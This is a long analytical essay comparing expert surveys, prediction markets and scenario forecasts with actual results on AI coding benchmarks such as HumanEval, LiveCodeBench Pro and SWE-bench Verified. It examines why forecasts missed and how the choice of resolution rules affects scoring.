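OpenAI's Codex had been solving short Python problems for about a year when the 2022 survey began. A later version, code-davinci-002, could solve nearly half of the HumanEval problems in July 2022. By October 2023, GPT-4 had been out for seven months, and even the older GPT-3.5 could solve about half of the introductory APPS problems on its first try.

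Alexander dates the Python milestone to 2021. If that is right, the 2016 respondents' forecast was five years too late, and the typical 2022 respondent predicted a future date for a milestone that had already been reached.

The organisers had kept every task from 2016 so that they could compare the answers, whether or not they thought an AI had already done it. Respondents may have assumed that any task on the list was still unsolved, and doubted their own reading of the question. Alexander checked this explanation against five tasks that, according to the judges he cites, ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. No AI had done these tasks when the respondents answered, so this confusion could not explain their forecasts, but the medians were still between four and ten years. Confusion about finished tasks may explain part of the Python error, but the researchers also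 badly overestimated how long AI would take to do tasks it was close to achieving.

Alexander suspects that people without a worked-out view name a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years, whatever the year is. Across all the tasks, the predicted dates slipped by a median of three years between 2016 and 2022, about half the six years that this habit alone would produce. The Python item fits this pattern poorly, because its date moved a year earlier and the expected wait fell from ten years to three. The researchers had apparently noticed that AI was getting better at code, but not that it could already write simple programs.

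In 2023 the experts gave at least an even chance that by 2028 an AI could build a whole website that handles payments, with no human help after the specification. That is only about three years after their date for quicksort, a much easier task.

### Why a date is harder to score than a percentage

The 2021 date for the Python milestone is disputable. A Rethink Priorities blog post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), counts the milestone as met by February 2023. 80,000 Hours thinks AI perhaps met the condition in 2023 and definitely did by 2024. A 2025 forecast could therefore be off by one to four years, depending on which date is used.

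Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. Public code contains many copies of quicksort, and a model trained on it can write the algorithm when a user asks for it by name. The survey described a system that gets only a specification and some examples, which could mean it has to work out the method itself. HumanEval does not settle this, because it describes each function in words. Benchmark scores avoid the ambiguity because a solution counts if it passes the tests.

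Feasibility makes the date even harder to pin down. If a lab could have built the system in less than a year, the task was feasible before anybody showed it working. A public demonstration in mid-2021 could mean that the task became feasible in mid-2020. If no lab tries, an outsider can't tell whether the task is feasible. *Scoring forecasts* accounts for this by allowing labs an extra year. It checks the predictions for the first five and a half years after the 2016 survey against what labs had shown publicly after six and a half.

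The score for a single item can depend heavily on how the forecast is estimated for a date between the ones that people gave. The median answers in 2016 were a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten. *Scoring forecasts* uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The post rounds down to the nearest stated probability, so the Python forecast after five and a half years counts as 10%, for a penalty of (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. A straight line between the two points would give 24% and a penalty of 0.57.

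The format of the question also changes the answers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of an event reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance after a fixed number of years. In 2023, the second group put an even chance of machines doing every human task 34 years away, and the first group put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally. They also note that their respondents are experts in AI, with no special skill in forecasting.

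The 2016 forecasts were reasonable as a set. Their Brier score over 32 tasks was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, and they would have scored worse if every date had been one and a half times as far away or correspondingly closer. But progress was faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The Python item fits that pattern, though it is only one event, shared by all three surveys.

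### LiveCodeBench Pro and the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids many of these problems by asking for forecasts of numbers that somebody will publish. The institute started this monthly survey in June 2025. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research, as well as 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments about world events.

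The fourth round, or wave, ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and included a question on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. This competitive-programming benchmark takes its problems from Codeforces, the ICPC (a university contest) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (for high-school students). Its creators keep adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. In the original paper, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, with one attempt at each and no outside tools.

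In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

The institute states that the question will resolve at 33% or more, so the highest score evidently counts, even though the problem set changes over time and later sets might be harder. The error for 2026 is therefore at least 19 percentage points, or 1.1 on the logit scale. That is more than twice the Metaculus crowd's error on introductory APPS problems in 2023. Any higher score before the question resolves will increase the error.

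#### Does a set of 15 problems prove anything?

A reader replying to the institute's post objected that the set had only 15 problems. When the question opened, four models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the scores of individual models implied.

| Forecast or result | Score | Problems out of 15 |
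|---|---|---|
| Best single model when the question opened | 7% | 1 |
| All models together when the question opened | 20% | 3 |
| Median expert, 2026 | 14% | about 2 |
| Median expert, 2030 | 33% | 5 |
| Top quarter of superforecasters, 2030 | 60% or more | 9 or more |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 5 |

With only 15 problems, each one is worth almost 7 percentage points. The median expert expected the best model to solve about one more problem by the end of 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved four more. Its score of 5 out of 15 is also a rough measure of ability. If the problems were a random sample of hard problems, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The low end of that range is very close to the experts' forecast.

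Luck alone is not a very good explanation. A model with a true success rate of 14% on every problem would solve five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time, and even less often if some problems were harder than others but the average were the same. However, several companies release models, and only the best result counts for the question. If four such models had independent luck, the chance that at least one would solve five or more would be about 18%. New sets of problems give more opportunities for a lucky score.

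The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which supports the objection if the aim is to measure how much AI improved. It is a weaker defence of the forecast, because the experts had to predict the published record on this benchmark, and a record on a small set can jump. A forecaster who took this into account would have predicted a higher score than they expected from a typical model.

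Comparing GPT-5.2's five solved problems with the three that earlier models had solved between them has a similar weakness, because those models together had four chances to solve each problem, while GPT-5.2's score is for one model. The reader's claim that GPT-5.2 added only two problems to the total also assumes that its five included the earlier three. If they didn't, the total rose by more than two.

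The set is small, so 33% is not a precise measure of ability, but the forecast for 2026 was still clearly too low. The 2026 and 2030 forecasts failed because of the same result, so they count as one miss.

#### How much the panel disagreed

Forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly double the median expert's figure. But superforecasters as a group don't seem to have been more optimistic than experts. Across the fourth wave, the two groups mostly gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

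Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts across all questions in the first three waves came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the LiveCodeBench Pro question was similar, many individual experts would have given some chance to a score of 33% in 2026 even though their best guess was lower. The miss shows that the typical best guess was too low, but it doesn't show that the experts were overconfident.

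#### Why the forecasts were low

The experts' two median forecasts imply that progress would slow. Going from one problem in 15 to 14% is a gain of about 0.8 on the logit scale in roughly a year, while going from 14% to 33% is a gain of 1.1 over the next four years, or less than 0.3 a year. A group's medians may not match any one person's forecast, but it is hard to see what evidence would have supported such a sharp slowdown.

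The panellists also had very little to extrapolate from, because scores on the hard problems had only just moved off zero and were still on the flat start of the S-shaped curve. Written rationales from the AI 2025 survey suggest another cause. Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that some had reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. The panellists could easily have made the same mistake with a benchmark that had "Hard" in its name and on which the best model had recently scored zero.

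The Forecasting Research Institute regards the result as part of a pattern, because experts and superforecasters in its earlier research also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

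## Crowd questions about SWE-bench opened in 2024

In March 2024, forecasters had as little information about SWE-bench as the LEAP panel later had about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The highest score had been about 2% for five months when a start-up reported one seven times as high. People then opened questions about the benchmark on Metaculus and Manifold, a site where users bet play money and the price of an answer serves as its probability.

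Most of these questions had between 9 and 26 participants. Several question-writers wrote only "SWE-bench" without specifying a version, although by August 2024 the benchmark had three versions with very different scores.

### The record on the full benchmark

Jimenez and colleagues had tested models in two settings, which forecasters came to call unassisted and assisted. Claude 2 scored 1.96% unassisted, when a keyword search chose the files it was given, and 4.8% assisted, when it was given the files that the human programmer had edited. Even when the search could select up to 27,000 tokens of text, it found none of the edited files in almost half of the tasks.

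The start-up Cognition avoided this handicap with Devin, an AI agent (a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps). Devin could open any file in the project, run the code, read the error messages and try again for up to 45 minutes. In Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks, or 13.86%. About 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes, which Cognition saw as a sign that working in repeated steps helped.

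The 570 tasks were a random quarter of the benchmark, and some traders thought this made the score misleading. In the comments on Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, one trader replied that the benchmark's creators had also tested GPT-4 on a random quarter. That reply is convincing because the sampling error for 570 tasks is about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, which is small next to a gain of 12 points.

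Most of the gain probably came from the agent design. GPT-4 Turbo had solved only 1.31% of the tasks with the keyword search. The benchmark's creators then built an agent, SWE-agent, around GPT-4, and the SWE-bench website lists its score as 12.47%.

By August 2024, Amazon's Q Developer agent held the official record of 19.75%. That month, Cosine's *Technical Report* announced 30.08% for Genie, a version of GPT-4o that the company had further trained on examples of how software engineers work. Genie never appeared on the official leaderboard. According to *Agentic Coding Strides Forward*, the leaderboard required developers to document how their systems worked, and Cosine wanted to keep that secret.

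The table shows how much scores differed across the three versions. Genie's Verified score comes from the podcast Latent Space, Aider's Lite score from Aider (2024), and the OpenHands scores from *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024). The December figure for Verified comes from the background to Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*.

| Date | System | Full (2,294 tasks) | Lite (300) | Verified (500) |
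|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, unassisted | 1.96% | – | – |
| March 2024 | Devin | 13.86% (570 tasks) | – | – |
| March 2024 | SWE-agent | 12.47% | – | – |
| May 2024 | Aider | – | 26.3% | – |
| August 2024 | Amazon Q Developer | 19.75% | – | 38.8% |
| August 2024 | Genie (unofficial) | 30.08% | 50.67% | 44% |
| November 2024 | OpenHands CodeAct 2.1 | – | 41.7% | 53% |
| December 2024 | Best score | 29.4% | – | 62.2% |

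Genie scored higher on Lite than on Verified, but OpenHands scored higher on Verified, so neither of the smaller sets was easier for every system.

Progress on the full benchmark slowed a lot after Devin. The top score rose from 1.96% to 13.86% in five months, a gain of 2.1 on the logit scale, then took more than nine months to reach 29.4%, a gain of 0.95. A forecaster who extended the earlier pace on that scale in March would have predicted nearly 90% by the end of the year.

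The slowdown may be partly due to developers submitting results to Verified instead of the full benchmark. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) found that entries on the Verified leaderboard surged between mid-September and mid-November 2024, until it had as many as Lite. The full benchmark also costs more to run because it has more than four times as many tasks as Verified. As with APPS, the record depended partly on which developers ran the test. A system that solved 62% of the Verified tasks would probably have beaten 29.4% on the full set if its developers had run it.

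### A forecast read off at the deadline

Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) opened on 24 March 2024, nine days after Cognition published its report, and covered scores achieved before 2025. The last median from its 25 forecasters was 30.9%, with a 50% interval from 29.4% to 34.8%. The question resolved at 29.4%.

The crowd's closing forecast was off by only 1.5 points, but by then there was little left to forecast. A record can't fall, so forecasters who know the current one can safely use it as the bottom of their range. The crowd's interval began almost exactly at the final result and extended upwards, as it would if forecasters knew the record and were allowing for a late improvement. These closing figures don't show what the crowd expected in the spring or summer.

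Whether the forecast's interval contained the result is an even weaker guide. The interval's unrounded lower bound was 29.44%. A displayed result of 29.4% means that the best system solved either 674 or 675 of the 2,294 tasks, and both counts fall just below that bound. One or two more solved tasks would have put the result inside the interval.

Genie's score of 30.08% had been public since August. If it had counted, the result would also have been inside the interval, less than a point below the median. Some forecasters may have stayed above 30% because they thought Genie might count.

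The crowd's baseline score, which also reflects earlier forecasts, was 59.1, about the same as on the 2022 APPS question. But very confident forecasts in the final weeks could account for much of that score, so it is weak evidence of how well the crowd did when the outcome was still open.

### What traders expected in September 2024

Manifold gives a better view of expectations before the end of the year. In Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Unassisted] in October 2024*, traders bet on what the record (SOTA is short for "state of the art") would be on 11 October. These were the prices on 20 September, next to those in Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Assisted] in October 2024*, which had the same deadline:

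| Record on 11 October 2024 | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 15–35% | 26% | 47% |
| 35–60% | 70% | 17% |
| 60–75% | 1.3% | 8% |
| 75–90% | 1.3% | 18% |
| 90–100% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the median for the unassisted record is about 43%. Many traders were probably betting that the market's creator would use Lite or Verified, where the records were already between 35% and 60%. A median of 43% would have been a strange forecast for the full benchmark, where the official record in August was about 20% and even Genie had only 30%. To reach 35%, a system would have had to beat Genie by at least 5 points within three weeks, and the official record was still below 30% at the end of the year.

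Traders also disagreed about which results to believe. One linked to Cosine's report and argued that the record was now at least 30%. Another thought that the leaderboard's entries were fake and placed a large order on 0–15%.

The assisted prices are inconsistent with the unassisted ones. A system that receives the right files should do at least as well as one that has to find them, but traders gave a 73% chance to an unassisted record above 35% and only a 44% chance to an assisted one. The possibility that nobody would submit assisted results doesn't explain the gap, because the old record of 4.8% would then stand, and traders gave only a 9% chance to an assisted record below 15%.

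The confusion is understandable, because agents had made the assisted and unassisted categories obsolete. Cognition noted that neither category strictly applied to Devin, which received no list of files but could look through the whole project. One participant in the assisted market suggested settling it the same way as the unassisted one if no new assisted results appeared. Another replied that "assisted" in the original paper meant that the researchers supplied the exact files to change, and the first participant accepted the correction.

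#### The same question on three benchmarks

Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?* was a longer-range forecast of the assisted record at the end of 2024. On 20 September, traders gave a 90% chance to a score of at least 20%, 46% to at least 40%, and 16% to at least 80%. Linear interpolation between the first two probabilities gives a median of about 38%.

The 38% figure was about 9 points above the final unassisted record on the full benchmark and 24 points below the best Verified score. Read literally, the market's rules excluded both results, because they required the developers to give the model the correct files.

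The 16% chance of reaching 80% was too high for any version of SWE-bench. The highest score on any version at the time was Genie's 50.67% on Lite, so reaching 80% by December would have required a gain of almost 30 points in about three months. Only 20 people had traded, and in a market that small a few bets can keep the price far from what most people believe.

The choice of benchmark version decided the outcome of Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*. After SWE-bench Verified came out, the creator asked traders whether to switch to it and promised to stay with the full benchmark if a majority objected. The market resolved "no", which fits only the full benchmark, since OpenHands reached 53% on Verified on 1 November.

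| Threshold for the end of 2024 | Full | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40% | No | Yes | Yes |
| More than 50% | No | Only if Genie counts | Yes |
| At least 80% | No | No | No |

The same ambiguity affected longer forecasts. About a year after Devin's release, traders in Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* gave an 89% chance to a score of at least 95%. The market's description refers to the original benchmark, on which a model may be unable to reach 95% without having seen the solutions. OpenAI's screening rejected about two-thirds of the tasks. OpenAI says the screening was probably overzealous, which means that many of the rejected tasks are solvable, but some clearly are not. Cognition found a Django task whose test requires the exact wording of an error message that a solver could not know. Devin solved it only when given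 the tests in a separate experiment.

### When would a system reach 75% on Verified?

Metaculus also had questions about when SWE-bench Verified scores would reach certain levels. *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) opened on 16 August 2024, three days after OpenAI published the Verified set. Its author later added "Verified version" to the title. On 22 February 2025, the median prediction from its nine forecasters was 29 July 2025, with a 50% interval from 23 February 2025 to 28 September 2026.

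The best published score at that point was o3's 71.7%. The record on the official leaderboard was still only 70.6% on 19 May 2025, when Gao and Tian (2025) announced in *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified* that ByteDance's coding agent had taken first place.

Three days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released two models that passed the threshold. *Introducing Claude 4* reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79.4% for Claude Opus 4. For these scores, each model attempted every task several times. Anthropic discarded patches that broke the project's existing tests, and a scoring model picked one of the rest. Neither step used the hidden tests. With a single attempt per task, Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and Opus 4 scored 72.5%.

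If any published score counts, then, Claude Sonnet 4 was the first system to reach 75%, and the crowd's median was 68 days too late. Other rules give other dates:

| What counts | First reached | System | Compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published score | 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, several attempts (80.2%) | 68 days earlier |
| A score on the official leaderboard | By 17 July 2025 | Trae Agent (75.2%) | At least 12 days earlier |
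| A score from a single attempt | After 17 July 2025 | – | Unclear |

The official leaderboard reached the threshold later. Martinez and Franch record a top score of 74.4% from the start-up Refact.ai in June, and 75.2% from ByteDance by 17 July. ByteDance's score equals 376 of the 500 tasks, one more than the threshold requires. Its system also chose between several candidate patches, but *Trae Agent* (2025) calls the score pass@1 because only the chosen patch was run on the hidden tests. A question that specifies "pass@1" can therefore still be open to dispute.

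#### How good was the forecast?

The forecast's median was about two months off, and its 50% interval contained both the May and July dates. But the interval was 19 months wide, and the forecast was made only three months before Claude 4 came out.

The forecast also contained an error that happened to make it more accurate. Its 25th percentile was one day after the snapshot, so the crowd was giving almost a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. This included 7.8% for dates before 14 August 2024, when no system had come close to 75%. Removing the past dates and rescaling the rest, as for the APPS question on competition problems, moves the median to roughly the 62nd percentile of the original forecast, probably around the start of 2026. That is more than seven months after Claude 4, so forecasters with the same beliefs who had kept their numbers up to date would have done much worse.

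### When would a system reach 90%?

Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) opened on 27 September 2024. In February 2025, its 13 forecasters had a median of September 2025 and a 50% interval from March 2025 to July 2026. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the first score above 90% in April 2026, which is inside the interval but about seven months later than the median. Later in 2025, with 15 forecasters, the median had moved to 7 January 2026, which was still too early.

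The February median date for 90% was only about two months after the one for 75%. That is a gain of 1.1 on the logit scale, slightly more than the best Verified score gained between August and December 2024, when progress was very fast. Reaching 90% took about eleven months from Claude 4. Systems passed 75% sooner than the forecasters expected but then took longer to get to 90%.

Probably no one held both views, though, because the forecasts contradict each other. A system that scores 90% has also passed 75%, so the 75% threshold can't be reached later. But the crowds gave a 75% chance that a system would score 90% by July 2026, and they didn't give the same chance to a score of 75% until September 2026. Probably different people answered the two questions, or some answered one and never updated their forecast. With 9 and 13 forecasters, one or two outdated forecasts can move a quartile by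 months.

Metaculus' companion question, *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), had even fewer forecasters, just one, when the site annulled it in November 2024.

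## The AI 2025 survey and the AI 2027 scenario on SWE-bench Verified

A survey at the end of 2024 drew hundreds of forecasters, compared with about a dozen for each of that year's Metaculus questions about SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest, a website with explainers about AI, ran the survey with two researchers from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. In one question, respondents forecast the best score on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025. The median forecast was 88%, and the actual best score was 80.9%.

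In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superhuman during 2027. In the scenario, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The actual best score at that point was about 75%.

Both forecasts were too high. They are not independent, because Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland worked on both.

### Who answered and what they were told

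The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The organisers had 421 respondents after filtering the data. Every question was optional, and 378 people answered the one about SWE-bench Verified. Other questions covered four more benchmarks, OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI.

AI Digest found most of the respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

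These views are common among people who work on AI safety and much rarer elsewhere. The median of 88% therefore comes from a group that expected very fast progress, and a broader group might have given a lower number. Some respondents may also have copied each other. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the LessWrong version of the organisers' report, mentions that well-known researchers such as Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford had shared their forecasts, and that some of their followers may have taken the survey too.

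Respondents could read a description of the benchmark, a chart of how long its tasks would take a software engineer, and the best score so far. The organisers told them that a typical professional would probably not solve every task.

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, a betting market on the same outcome, sets out the survey's resolution rules. An AI system could use any tools or scaffold, within these limits:

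- It could not submit several answers and keep the one that passed the hidden tests.
- It could not use the internet if the human engineers it was compared with had no access.
- Its computing time could not cost more than a human's wages for the same work.
- If there was evidence that contamination had raised a score substantially, the organisers would adjust or disqualify it.

A system could apparently still make several attempts and choose one by its own judgement, as long as the cost was low enough. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with such a method, above the official result of 80.9%. Outsiders don't know how many attempts the model made, so they can't check the cost. Counting this score would have reduced the survey's error only slightly, from 7.1 points to about 6.

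### Where did the forecasts start from?

The best score when the survey opened was 55%, from Amazon's Q Developer agent. On 20 December, about three weeks later, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of 71.7%. The record on the official leaderboard rose to only 62.2% that month.

Binksmith and colleagues left o3's best-of-five score out of their May 2025 progress report. By their count, the record rose from 55% to 62% in December and to 70% by May. But Epoch AI's early 2026 review of the survey, written with the organisers, gives the starting score as 55%, and as 71.7% after o3.

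Respondents also started from different scores. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and Epoch AI found that some people with lower forecasts had reasoned from a score of 55%.

How well the forecasters seem to have judged the speed of progress depends greatly on the starting point chosen, though the error stays the same.

| Starting score | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Actual gain as a share of the forecast |
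|---|---|---|---|
| 55.0% (survey opens) | 33.0 points | 25.9 points | 78% |
| 62.2% (leaderboard, December 2024) | 25.8 points | 18.7 points | 72% |
| 71.7% (o3, reported) | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 56% |

The leaderboard's 62.2% seems the fairest starting point for a respondent who answered in January, because the final result was also a single-attempt score. From there, scores rose almost three-quarters as much as the median respondent expected. A respondent who started from o3's 71.7% without adjusting it was comparing a best-of-five score with a future single-attempt score, and would have forecast too high a result even with a good sense of the trend.

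The error was −0.55 on the logit scale, almost the same as the Metaculus crowd's error on the 2022 APPS question. In percentage points, this error was larger (−7.1 against −4.8).

### The effect of o3

Of the 413 forecasters in the AI 2025 survey, 138 answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after. These counts come from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an invitation to the next survey that also ranks the project's staff among the forecasters.

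Binksmith and colleagues found that the later forecasts were generally more bullish. If that was true for SWE-bench Verified, the later group's median was at least 88%, because the median of a combined group lies between the medians of its two parts. The news about o3 would then have moved the typical forecast further above the final result.

The effect was clearest on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Epoch AI's reviewer, who had also expected a higher score, thinks many people updated slightly too far. The 24% figure came from OpenAI's own testing, and o3's highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%.

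Still, o3 was a useful signal on FrontierMath, where forecasts made after it were much closer to the result than earlier ones. It seems to have helped less on SWE-bench Verified, because scores were already high and forecasters already optimistic.

Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, shared this earlier optimism. She registered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before the announcement, and finished third overall despite overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project answered after the announcement and finished tenth, but SWE-bench Verified was his worst question relative to other forecasters because his forecast was too high. So even some people who forecast well overall overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

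### How uncertain were the respondents?

Respondents could add an 80% interval. For SWE-bench Verified, 146 people gave a valid one, and 127 of these intervals (87%) contained 80.9%. If everyone were perfectly calibrated, 117 would contain it on average.

Most of these respondents had therefore allowed for a score well below the group's median. For example, someone whose best guess was 88% might have given a range of 75% to 95%, and the result would have fallen well inside it. The typical respondent who gave an interval was not overconfident, even though the typical best guess was too high.

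The 146 intervals are weak evidence of calibration because they all concern one number. Fewer than 40% of those who answered the question gave an interval, and they may have thought more carefully than the rest. But coverage on the survey's other benchmarks was similar on average. Across all five benchmarks, it averaged 81% and ranged from 70% on Cybench, the cybersecurity test, to 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

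### Why 88% seemed reasonable

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found three main arguments for a high score. The first was that reasoning models such as o3 are especially good at coding tasks. The second was that companies were working hard to raise this particular score. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some engineers' jobs consist of improving the result. The third was that scores on the steep part of an S-shaped curve usually approach the top quickly, and the starting score of about 72% already seemed close to it.

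All of these arguments support fast progress, but only the last one implies a particular score. Many respondents forecast a score close to 90% because they thought the benchmark would saturate there.

Epoch AI's reviewer agreed with the arguments and was slightly puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. He doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down to 80%, because separate analyses estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. Epoch AI had also run many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of them. He concluded that the models might still be unable to do some of the tasks, or that the shortfall might be due to chance, and he didn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much because of it.

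The 87% figure counts every task that at least one of the models had solved, including those that only one model solved, perhaps by luck. The median respondent expected that a year later a single system would score slightly higher than all of these models combined. This was possible, since a new model could solve tasks that none of the earlier ones had. But it would have required one system to reliably solve nearly every task known to be within reach, and models at the time were not that reliable.

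SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was clearly too high. The median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (a forecast of 40% against a result of 40.7%) and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks (1.1 against 1.13). It was too low on OSWorld, a test of using a computer (60% against 72.6%), and on Cybench (62% against 82%). A general belief in fast progress can't explain the error on its own, because the same respondents underestimated two benchmarks that started from much lower scores.

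People who expected very capable AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Their forecasts for the five benchmarks were slightly less accurate, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### How the record rose

The official record rose unevenly during the year. In midwinter, a trader commented on the Manifold market that it had risen by 8 points in December and a couple more in early January, but had not changed in over 30 days. Another trader later noted that it had gained only 2.4 points in three months.

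The table lists scores for single submissions with no reported selection step separately from scores for systems that chose between several attempts. The official leaderboard includes both kinds, so its records have their own column.

| Date | Official leaderboard record | Model alone, one attempt | Model with several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 62.2% | – | 71.7% (o3, best of five) |
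| February 2025 | 64.6% | 62.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| March 2025 | 65.4% (Augment Agent) | – | – |
| May 2025 | 70.6% | 72.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 80.2% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| July 2025 | 75.2% (Trae Agent) | – | – |
| August 2025 | – | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1), 74.9% (GPT-5) | – |
| September 2025 | – | – | 82% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| November 2025 | – | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) | – |

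GPT-5's score is not fully comparable with the others, because OpenAI tested its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 would score 71.5% on the full set if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it solved them all. Its 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 therefore doesn't show that it would score higher on the full set.

The scores of Anthropic's Sonnet models show why a forecast near 88% seemed reasonable in advance. Their single-attempt scores were 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. On the logit scale, which allows for the S-shaped curve, they rose fairly steadily, by about 1.67 in 11 months. Continuing at that rate until the end of December gives 89%, almost exactly the survey's median. Progress on the logit scale slowed to about half that rate over the rest of the year, so even a forecast made this way in May would have been 8 points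 too high.

### Other forecasts of the same score

In February 2025, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team asked the same question in its own community on Metaculus. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025) was 94.2%, with a 50% interval from 90.5% to 96.9%. The question was open for eight days and had ten forecasters.

This forecast missed by 13.3 points, or 1.34 on the logit scale, which is more than twice the survey's error. The result was also far outside the interval. If the forecasters' uncertainty was roughly bell-shaped on the logit scale, they gave a score of 80.9% or less about a 5% chance.

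The students made their forecast while the leaderboard was at a standstill. The question's scale started at 64.6%, apparently the official record at the time, so the median implied a gain of about 30 points in less than eleven months. If 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty and would fail a correct solver, no system can legitimately score above 90% to 95%, and the group's median is close to the top of that range.

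This is weak evidence about forecasters in general because it comes from ten people in one student group. But the Metaculus forecast of when a model would reach 90% was similarly optimistic in the same month.

The public questions did better, mainly because people could keep updating their forecasts. By late October 2025, the 51 traders on Manifold gave a 59% chance to a score between 75% and 85%, 31% to one between 85% and 90%, and 5% to anything higher. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the median is about 83%. The last estimate on the public version of the Metaculus question was 81.8%.

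| Forecast | Date | Forecasters | Median | Result minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 378 | 88% | −7.1 points |
| Harvard group on Metaculus | February 2025 | 10 | 94.2% | −13.3 points |
| Manifold | Late October 2025 | 51 | about 83% | about −2 points |
| Public question on Metaculus | Last estimate | – | 81.8% | −0.9 points |

The late forecasts were much easier to make. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 82% with several attempts, and only two months were left. The Manifold traders still gave more than a one-in-three chance to a score of at least 85%.

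In an early comment on Manifold, a trader thought that somebody had already passed 75% in private, or could do so with a couple of months of engineering and no new model. In that case, the final score would depend on how many tasks were faulty. The trader expected a score above 90% if 3% were faulty and below 90% if 7% were. This assumed that faulty tasks were the only remaining obstacle, but the best models turned out to be failing many valid tasks as well.

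### AI 2027's forecast of 85%

AI 2027, published on 3 April 2025, describes the AI agents of mid-2025 as impressive but unreliable and forecasts in a footnote that they will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. It does not define "mid-2025" or state the starting score, and people later disagreed about both.

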